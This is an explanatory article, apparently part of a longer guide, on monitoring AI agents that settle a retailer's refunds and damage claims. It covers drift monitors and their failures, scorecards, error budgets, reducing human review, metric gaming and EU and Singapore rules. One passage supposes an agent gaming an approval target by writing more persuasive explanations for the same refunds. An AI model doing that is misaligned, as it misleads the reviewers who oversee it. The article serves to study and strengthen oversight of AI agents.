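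The monitor did not transfer between models. Dubey calibrated it on agents running Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, where guessing scores 0.5, and it raised alarms on 75% of successful runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on successful Llama runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885. Both models are small, but the retailer should expect to recalibrate such a monitor whenever it changes its agent's model.

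Even 0.885 partly reflects how well the monitor detects faults that Dubey caused on purpose, such as loops, broken tools and corrupted documents. In 30 runs without planted faults, 11 failed. Without recalibration for these runs, the monitor ranked the failures no better than chance, and it caught only one of three invented figures. Seven of the failed runs ended without an answer, and a five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven.

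A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. On 1,882 runs collected by another project, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745. But with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would. Most of these runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, so the CUSUM had little time to build up.

Simple checks of the answer worked better than the monitor. One recalculated the agent's total from the data its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of the correct runs. On 120 later runs, the same checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

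The retailer could similarly calculate each refund from the receipt, which would have caught the £180 payment for the coffee machine. But a calculation can't show whether a cracked kettle broke in transit, and it will be wrong if the receipt is wrong.

Dubey also used the checks to repair failed runs by returning the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts. Retrying from there fixed 16% of the failed runs. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%. Giving it the detailed finding, which often included the right total, fixed only 36%, though the difference between 45% and 36% could be due to chance.

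### Monitors tested in simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 behavioural measures into one stability index and reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when agents drift. Those figures come entirely from 847 simulated workflows, and the simulation also supplied the correct answers. The methods section describes simulated time, although parts of the paper read as if the data came from real companies, including a reference to observation windows of up to 18 months. The results show what would happen under Rath's assumptions, not how often deployed agents drift.

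The list of measures may still be useful, but combining them into an index can hide a change in the most important one that separate charts would show at once. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", yet it makes up only a fifteenth of the score. If it went from perfectly stable to completely unstable while the other measures stayed the same, the index would drop from, say, 0.94 to 0.87, still well above the alarm threshold of 0.75.

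*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) also uses synthetic data. Its monitor converts an agent's stated reasoning into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the average embedding of the agent's latest 100 runs with that of approved runs. In a simulation, the monitor correctly separated 10 unchanged agents from 7 altered ones, but the alterations were large.

Their warning about thresholds applies to real data as well. A common method splits 500 approved runs into two halves and measures how far apart their averages fall by chance. But the monitor compares 500 approved runs with only 100 new ones, and the smaller sample is noisier:

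Two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

In use: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The second comparison has 50% more variance. In the simulation, this caused false alarms for about 90% of healthy agents in the highest-risk group, when the target was 5%. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 solved the problem.

In a simulation in Dubey's paper, a monitor passed suspicious steps to a judge model that was assumed to catch 90% of failures. Together, they detected 82% as many failures as a judge that checked every step. When Dubey tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught only 55% of failures. With that rate in the simulation, the 82% fell to 43%.

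Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending an agent when its supplier changes the model, because the old baseline no longer applies. High-risk agents would then need at least 500 new approved runs. That is a demanding requirement, but Dubey's result on live agents suggests that keeping the old baseline could be worse.

### Reading the metrics together

Looking at two metrics together often narrows the search.

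| Change | Likely explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate down, audited error rate steady | Stricter reviewers | Whether staff are rejecting more correct decisions |
| Approval rate steady, audited error rate up | Weaker review | Planted tests and review times |
| Volume (decisions or tool calls) up, number of tasks steady | Loops | Repeated actions within one task |
| Error rate up in every version | Inputs, tools or the supplier | The mix of cases, tool errors and fixed test cases |
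| Error rate up in one version | The release | Which components changed, followed by a replay |

For example, suppose the approval rate drops from 94% to 90% while auditors still find 50 mistakes per 1,000 reviewed decisions. If staff catch 40 of them, as before, they now reject 60 correct decisions instead of 20. Now suppose the approval rate stays at 94% but mistakes rise from 50 to 80 per 1,000. If staff still reject 20 correct decisions, they are catching only 40 of the 80 mistakes, and 40 get through instead of 10.

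The approval rate and error rate must cover the same decisions. If the larger claims that staff review get harder, staff would be right to approve fewer of them, even if the fleet's overall error rate holds steady. Agent versions must also be compared on similar work.

### From an alarm to its cause

On a Thursday, the retailer's auditors finish checking Monday's sample of 300 damage claims and find 48 errors, or 16%. The usual rate is 10%, and a rate above the chart's upper limit of 15.2% triggers an alarm. They check the samples from Tuesday and Wednesday too, and over the three days they find 144 errors in 900 claims. Half of the customers have had version 4.3 since Monday, while the others still have version 4.2.

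The release is an obvious possible cause, but the engineers check the records first, because a logging fault would make every later comparison unreliable. Each claim has one decision identifier, the test cases have their labels, and the log matches the payment system's records. The auditors also re-mark 60 old claims without seeing the earlier verdicts. They get the same error rate as before, so they haven't become stricter.

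The next possible cause is a change in the mix of claims. At the usual error rates of 6% for visible damage and 22% for hidden faults, hidden faults would have to grow from 25% of claims to about 63% to produce an overall error rate of 16%. They are still at 25%, so the mix does not explain the increase.

Version 4.2 got 45 of its 450 audited claims wrong (10%), and version 4.3 got 99 of 450 wrong (22%). The software assigned customers to the versions at random, so harder cases are unlikely to explain the difference. The component hashes show that version 4.3 has a new prompt and a new build of the surrounding software.

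The time of day helps to separate those two changes. Between 6pm and 10pm, version 4.3 got 72 of 180 claims wrong (40%). At other times it got 27 of 270 wrong, the usual 10%. A bad prompt would probably cause mistakes all day. The tool log shows that the photograph server is slow in the evening, and version 4.3 waits only 10 seconds for a photograph, compared with 30 in version 4.2. Half of its evening photograph lookups timed out, and it usually refused those claims. Failed lookups had jumped on Monday evening, so an alarm on tool errors would have found the problem three days earlier.

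Auditors count the agent's mistakes before review, so reviewers can't have caused these errors, but reviewers do affect how many reach customers. Staff approved about 90% of version 4.3's decisions on larger evening claims, the same share as before the release. If they had caught 80% of the mistakes and rejected 2% of the correct decisions, the approval rate would have dropped to about 67%. Their screen showed the agent's reason for refusing a claim but didn't show that the photograph was missing.

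Finally, the engineers replay the 180 evening claims. In an ordinary replay, version 4.3 gets only 18 wrong, because the stored photographs load immediately. The prompt is therefore not the cause. Photographs also loaded immediately in the replays before release, which explains why nobody noticed the fault. When the engineers add the delays recorded on those evenings, version 4.3 gets 71 wrong. They then keep the delays but restore the 30-second limit, and errors fall to 19. Only the time limit differed between those two runs, so the shorter limit caused the extra errors.

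## Acting on the figures and reporting them

By Thursday afternoon, the retailer's engineers know that version 4.3 wrongly refuses damage claims because it waits only 10 seconds for a photograph. The retailer still has to decide what to do about the version, how to repair the harm, and whom to tell.

### A scorecard

A scorecard covers Monday to Wednesday, when each version handled half of the customers. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

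| | Refunds, version 4.2 | Refunds, version 4.3 | Damage claims, version 4.2 | Damage claims, version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision volume | 12,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Approval rate | 94.0% of 600 | 94.3% of 600 | 94.0% of 900 | 93.7% of 900 |
| Catch rate | 82% of 280 (77% to 86%) | Same tests | 78% of 280 (73% to 82%) | Same tests |
| Audited error rate | 2.0% of 750 (1.2% to 3.3%) | 2.1% of 750 (1.3% to 3.4%) | 10.0% of 450 (7.6% to 13.1%) | 22.0% of 450 (18.4% to 26.1%) |
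| Severe errors in the audit | 0 of 750 (0% to 0.5%) | 0 of 750 (0% to 0.5%) | 0 of 450 (0% to 0.8%) | 0 of 450 (0% to 0.8%) |

Volume and approval are complete counts, so they need no interval. The catch rate comes from four weeks of planted tests, at 20 a day. Auditors write the planted proposals, so the tests measure the staff, and the catch rate is the same for both versions. Staff may still catch fewer of one version's real mistakes, as happened when version 4.3 refused claims without telling staff that the photograph was missing.

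Only the audited error rate shows the fault. A manager who saw just the first two rows would think the versions were equally good. The zeros in the last row don't rule out severe errors, since finding none in 750 audited refunds is consistent with about 60 among 12,000. The retailer should also list every severe error that customers or staff report.

The engineer on duty needs the scorecard every morning, mainly to check volume and alarms. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP04 Define and track KPIs for agent workflows* recommends a weekly report that technical and business staff read together, and a quarterly check that the definitions still suit the business. It also recommends tracking cost and customer satisfaction, which this scorecard lacks. There is no agreed schedule. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST asked how often to monitor and which events should trigger a new evaluation,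 and their report lists both as open questions.

AWS suggests observing for two to four weeks to set a baseline, then using software that adjusts it automatically. It argues that such software catches gradual degradation that fixed thresholds miss. But a moving baseline can also hide a slow rise, so the retailer should keep at least one fixed limit on the same page.

### Responses fixed in advance

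A participant in the NIST workshop complained that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, recommend writing down beforehand how a team will respond when a service misses its target. Without such a document, the engineers who built version 4.3 might argue for collecting another week of data while customers keep losing valid claims.

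| Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A control chart raises an alarm | Investigate the same day | Engineer on duty |
| A decision type exceeds its error limit and nobody knows why | Restore human review for that type | Refunds manager |
| The errors come from one kind of case | Limit the agent to other kinds and give these to staff | Refunds manager |
| A new version is clearly worse than the old one | Return to the old version | Engineer on duty |
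| A severe error occurs, or payments don't match the log | Stop the affected action | Anyone on the team |

Version 4.3 meets the condition for a return to version 4.2. Its error rate on claims is 12 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points, and it is no better at refunds.

Restoring review would work badly here. Version 4.3 handles about 400 claims each evening, and staff already review about 120 of them. Reviewing the other 280 at three minutes each would take 14 hours, and staff would still miss most of the mistakes unless their screen showed when a photograph had failed to load.

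Going back to an old version doesn't always help either. If the courier had changed its delivery records, both versions would misread them. The retailer must also restore the old software without restoring an old returns policy, or the agents will refuse returns that are now valid.

Changing the version doesn't correct decisions the agents have already made. Over the three evenings, about 600 of version 4.3's photograph lookups timed out, causing about 360 extra errors. Because the log records each timeout, staff can reopen those claims without waiting for customers to complain.

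### Error budgets

Software engineers have long had to balance new releases against reliability. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how a team at Google might strike that balance for an online game. The team sets a service-level objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, so a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail up to 1,000 of them.

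While the service meets its objective, the team keeps releasing new code. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the error budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its objective. Changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so a halt removes the most common source of new faults. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week error budget, the team must write a postmortem that includes at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. Thurgood describes the policy as permission to work only on reliability when the data show a need for it, not as a punishment.

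Suppose the retailer's objective is for 96% of decisions to be right. The fleet makes 280,000 decisions in four weeks, so its budget is 11,200 errors. At the usual rate of 3.6% it makes 10,080, which is 90% of the budget. Version 4.3 added 360, bringing the total to 10,440. If nobody had noticed the fault, it would have added 120 errors a day and used up the budget on the tenth day.

The 20% rule would work poorly for this fleet. Version 4.3 would have needed 19 days to cause 2,240 extra errors, and the error budget would have run out long before then. The rule suits a service that rarely fails, but routine mistakes use most of the retailer's budget. The retailer could instead compare each incident with the 1,120 errors left after the routine ones. Version 4.3 used 32% of that remainder, which would require a postmortem.

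The retailer has to estimate its errors from audits, whereas a web server can count its failed requests. With 500 refunds and 300 claims checked each day, the four-week estimate of 10,080 errors has a 95% margin of error of about 630. The policy should state whether releases stop when the estimate exceeds the budget or as soon as the upper end of the interval does. Stopping at the upper end protects customers better but will sometimes delay a good release needlessly.

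The halt must cover changes to prompts, tools and permission rules as well as code, but it can't prevent a supplier from changing the model. In the Google example, a team may keep releasing new features if another team's service caused the outage and that other team has frozen its own releases. The retailer can't order its supplier to freeze its releases, but it can choose a fixed model snapshot or another host.

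Severe errors need a separate rule because an error budget counts every error equally. After the fault in version 4.3, the retailer still has 760 errors left in its budget, and sending a customer's bank details to a stranger would use only one of them. Under the separate rule, the first such error stops every agent from sending account details. The retailer contacts the customer and checks whether data protection law requires a report to the regulator, which is generally due within 72 hours in the EU and UK. The agents can send account details again only after engineers have found the cause, tested the repair and obtained a named manager's consent.

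The stop should be as narrow as safety allows. If one leaked account number shut down the whole fleet, staff would have 10,000 decisions a day to make by hand, and managers would soon hesitate to use the rule.

### Reducing review when approval is high

When staff approve nearly everything, managers often propose to stop asking for their approval. Review is expensive. At three minutes each, the retailer's 1,000 daily reviews take 50 hours, the work of about seven people. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants saw the cost of keeping people involved as a barrier to monitoring, and cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Staff who no longer check routine cases may also check the difficult ones more carefully, because their attention is limited.

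However, a high approval rate may only mean that staff have stopped checking the agents' decisions, as seems to have happened with many of Anthropic's testers. This automation bias is one of the risks that Singapore's guidance on agents addresses, according to *Singapore Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (ypyl, 2026). If staff approved decisions without checking them, the approvals are not evidence that the agents can work alone.

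The retailer can decide whether review is worthwhile for each decision type by comparing its cost with the cost of the mistakes it prevents. Suppose an hour of review costs £20, staff catch 78% of wrong claims, and auditors have estimated the error rates and the average cost of a mistake.

| | Larger claims paid in store credit | Larger claims paid to a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed a day | 200 | 400 |
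| Error rate | 3% | 6% |
| Approval rate | 96% | 93% |
| Mistakes caught a day | 4.7 | 18.7 |
| Average cost of a mistake | £25 | £60 |
| Loss prevented a day | £117 | £1,123 |
| Cost of review a day | £200 | £400 |

The approval rates differ by only three points, but review loses money on store credit and prevents losses of almost three times its cost on bank payments. A rule such as "stop reviewing anything with over 90% approval" would end review of both.

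If staff caught only 13.6% of wrong bank payments, they would prevent a loss of about £196 a day, less than the £400 that review costs. More careful review would still be well worth paying for, so the retailer should try to improve the review, for instance with a better screen or shorter shifts, before concluding that it isn't needed.

Reviewing store-credit claims saves more than it costs only if more than about 5.1% of them are wrong. The retailer should therefore have auditors check enough of these claims to show that the error rate is lower. If they check 600 and find 18 errors, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 4.7%, so even the upper end is just below the threshold. The audit must use a random sample of claims handled by the current agent version.

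The worst possible mistake should also be small and reversible, because no affordable audit can rule out a rare severe error. Planted tests should show that staff can catch the mistakes, so managers know what protection they are giving up. The retailer should try the change on a random half of the claims first. If complaints and audited losses stay within the expected range, the retailer can extend it to the rest.

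Some review should continue even then. Checking a random 20 of the 200 claims each day takes staff one hour, keeps them in practice and gives an early warning if the cases become harder. Full review should resume automatically when the agent version changes or the error rate passes 5%.

### When a metric becomes a target

The NIST workshop participants named Goodhart's law as a major difficulty: a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. The approval rate is vulnerable to both because it is very easy to collect and inflate.

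| Target | How to meet it without better decisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More decisions | Split one refund into two | Count refunds per order and settled tasks |
| Higher approval rate | Approve quickly, or send staff only easy cases | Planted tests, with fixed rules for what staff review |
| Higher catch rate | Plant obvious mistakes, or reject everything doubtful | Use real mistakes and measure false rejections |
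| Lower error rate | Relabel errors, or hand hard cases to staff | Independent auditors, with a separate count of handed-over cases |
| Fewer severe errors | Record them as minor | A written definition and a second assessor |

Sales targets at the US bank Wells Fargo are a well-known example of inflated volume. Employees under pressure to sell opened accounts and applied for credit cards without customers' permission, which raised the number of accounts. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank $100 million for this.

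English ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes evidence that some services "corrected" slower response times to just under the limit. The retailer could similarly record wrongful refusals as customer misunderstandings. Relabelling a quarter of its 360 daily errors would lower its error rate from 3.6% to 2.7%.

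Surgeons can lower their death rates by choosing healthier patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that the operations then shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. The self-driving companies that allegedly picked easier roads to reduce their disengagements faced the same incentive.

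An agent can also exploit a target without anyone at the retailer intending it. If engineers keep whichever prompt gets the most approvals, they may end up with an agent that writes more persuasive explanations for the same refunds. They should choose prompts by audited error rate, with the explanation hidden from the auditor.

People shouldn't control the labels behind a metric used to judge their own work. Thurgood's error budget includes rules for miscategorised errors. A team must work on reliability if it miscategorised errors that would otherwise have broken the objective, but it may continue with new features if the miscategorised errors used up budget without affecting any users. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. The retailer could likewise have an auditor from outside the refunds team recheck 50 relabelled cases each month.

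Using several metrics together makes manipulation harder, but not impossible. For example, handing hard claims to staff lowers the error rate and may also raise the approval rate. Tying staff bonuses to any single figure in the scorecard is therefore risky, even if that figure is useful for finding faults.

### What law and official guidance require

Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that settles claims for broken kettles probably isn't high-risk, but a model that scored the retailer's individual reviewers might be, because the high-risk list also includes systems that evaluate workers.

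The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must:

- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
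- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them
- suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

Six months of logs would not be enough for some of the retailer's own purposes. It needs at least 13 months of logs to compare this January's returns with last January's, though data protection law may require it to remove customers' details sooner.

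The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It lists the evidence a company needs to show oversight, including a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A table of responses like the retailer's would provide part of that evidence, if staff also record each time they use it.

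The legal threshold for a serious incident is higher than the retailer's threshold for a severe error. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A wrong payment of £5,000 might fall outside this definition but would still deserve an investigation.

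These deployer duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a company often changes its agents, their version history could help show whether a significant change has occurred.

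Providers have a separate duty of post-market monitoring. They must collect and review experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs corrective action. The 2026 regulation dropped a plan for a binding template and requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

This duty's start date is less clear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but post-market monitoring and incident reporting by providers are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to some AI in regulated products. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so it is uncertain what providers must do in the meantime. Some monitoring duties may not have moved to 2027 or 2028.

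Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework on 22 January (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and a regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, updated it on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises its four parts as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The retailer's £100 limit on unreviewed refunds is an example of limiting risk in advance.

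The framework applies to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, including those that buy their agents from a supplier. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A retailer, for example, couldn't defend its agent's wrongful refusal just by blaming the supplier.

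In the United States, NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring describes problems but sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds", limits on how far performance may move from its baseline before someone reviews or corrects the system. The report proposes no values, partly because monitoring depends so much on how the system is used. The retailer therefore has to justify its own 4% budget by what mistakes cost it and its customers.

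### Error rates in platforms' public reports

Few companies publish error rates for their agents, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on content moderation. Moderation resembles agents' work in that software often decides whether to remove a post. According to the European Commission, the reports must include the number of items removed and the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Platforms must also report out-of-court disputes and suspensions of users for misusing the service.

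Early reports used different formats and categories. A common template took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that most providers report once a year, while services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice. The large services' first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026. These reports break down the data by type of content, member state and month, much as the retailer breaks down its figures by decision type.

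The European Commission says the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, for example on scams or the protection of minors. Error rates are harder to compare because they depend on how each platform finds its mistakes. Suppose software removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 30,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 12,000 posts.

| Method | Error rate |
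|---|---|
| Restored posts divided by all removals | 1.2% |
| Restored posts divided by appeals | 40% |
| Random audit of 2,000 removals that finds 100 mistakes | 5% |

All three figures could describe the same software. The first counts every removal without an appeal as correct, so a platform with a confusing appeals page would appear more accurate. The second covers only removals that users disputed. The audit gives the best estimate of wrongful removals, but it leaves out harmful posts the software missed. A platform could reduce its wrongful removals by removing only the most obvious cases and leaving more scams online.

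The mix of content also affects the error rate, as it does with refunds and damage claims. A platform with a lot of easily recognised spam can have a lower overall error rate than another platform even if it handles threats worse. Comparing the same category in the same language would remove some of this effect, but the platforms' rules would still differ.

Published figures can also change. Snap, which runs Snapchat, released its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). The new version links to the original, so readers can compare them. When late audit results change an error rate the retailer has already reported, it should publish a new version that links to the original and gives the date and reason for the correction.
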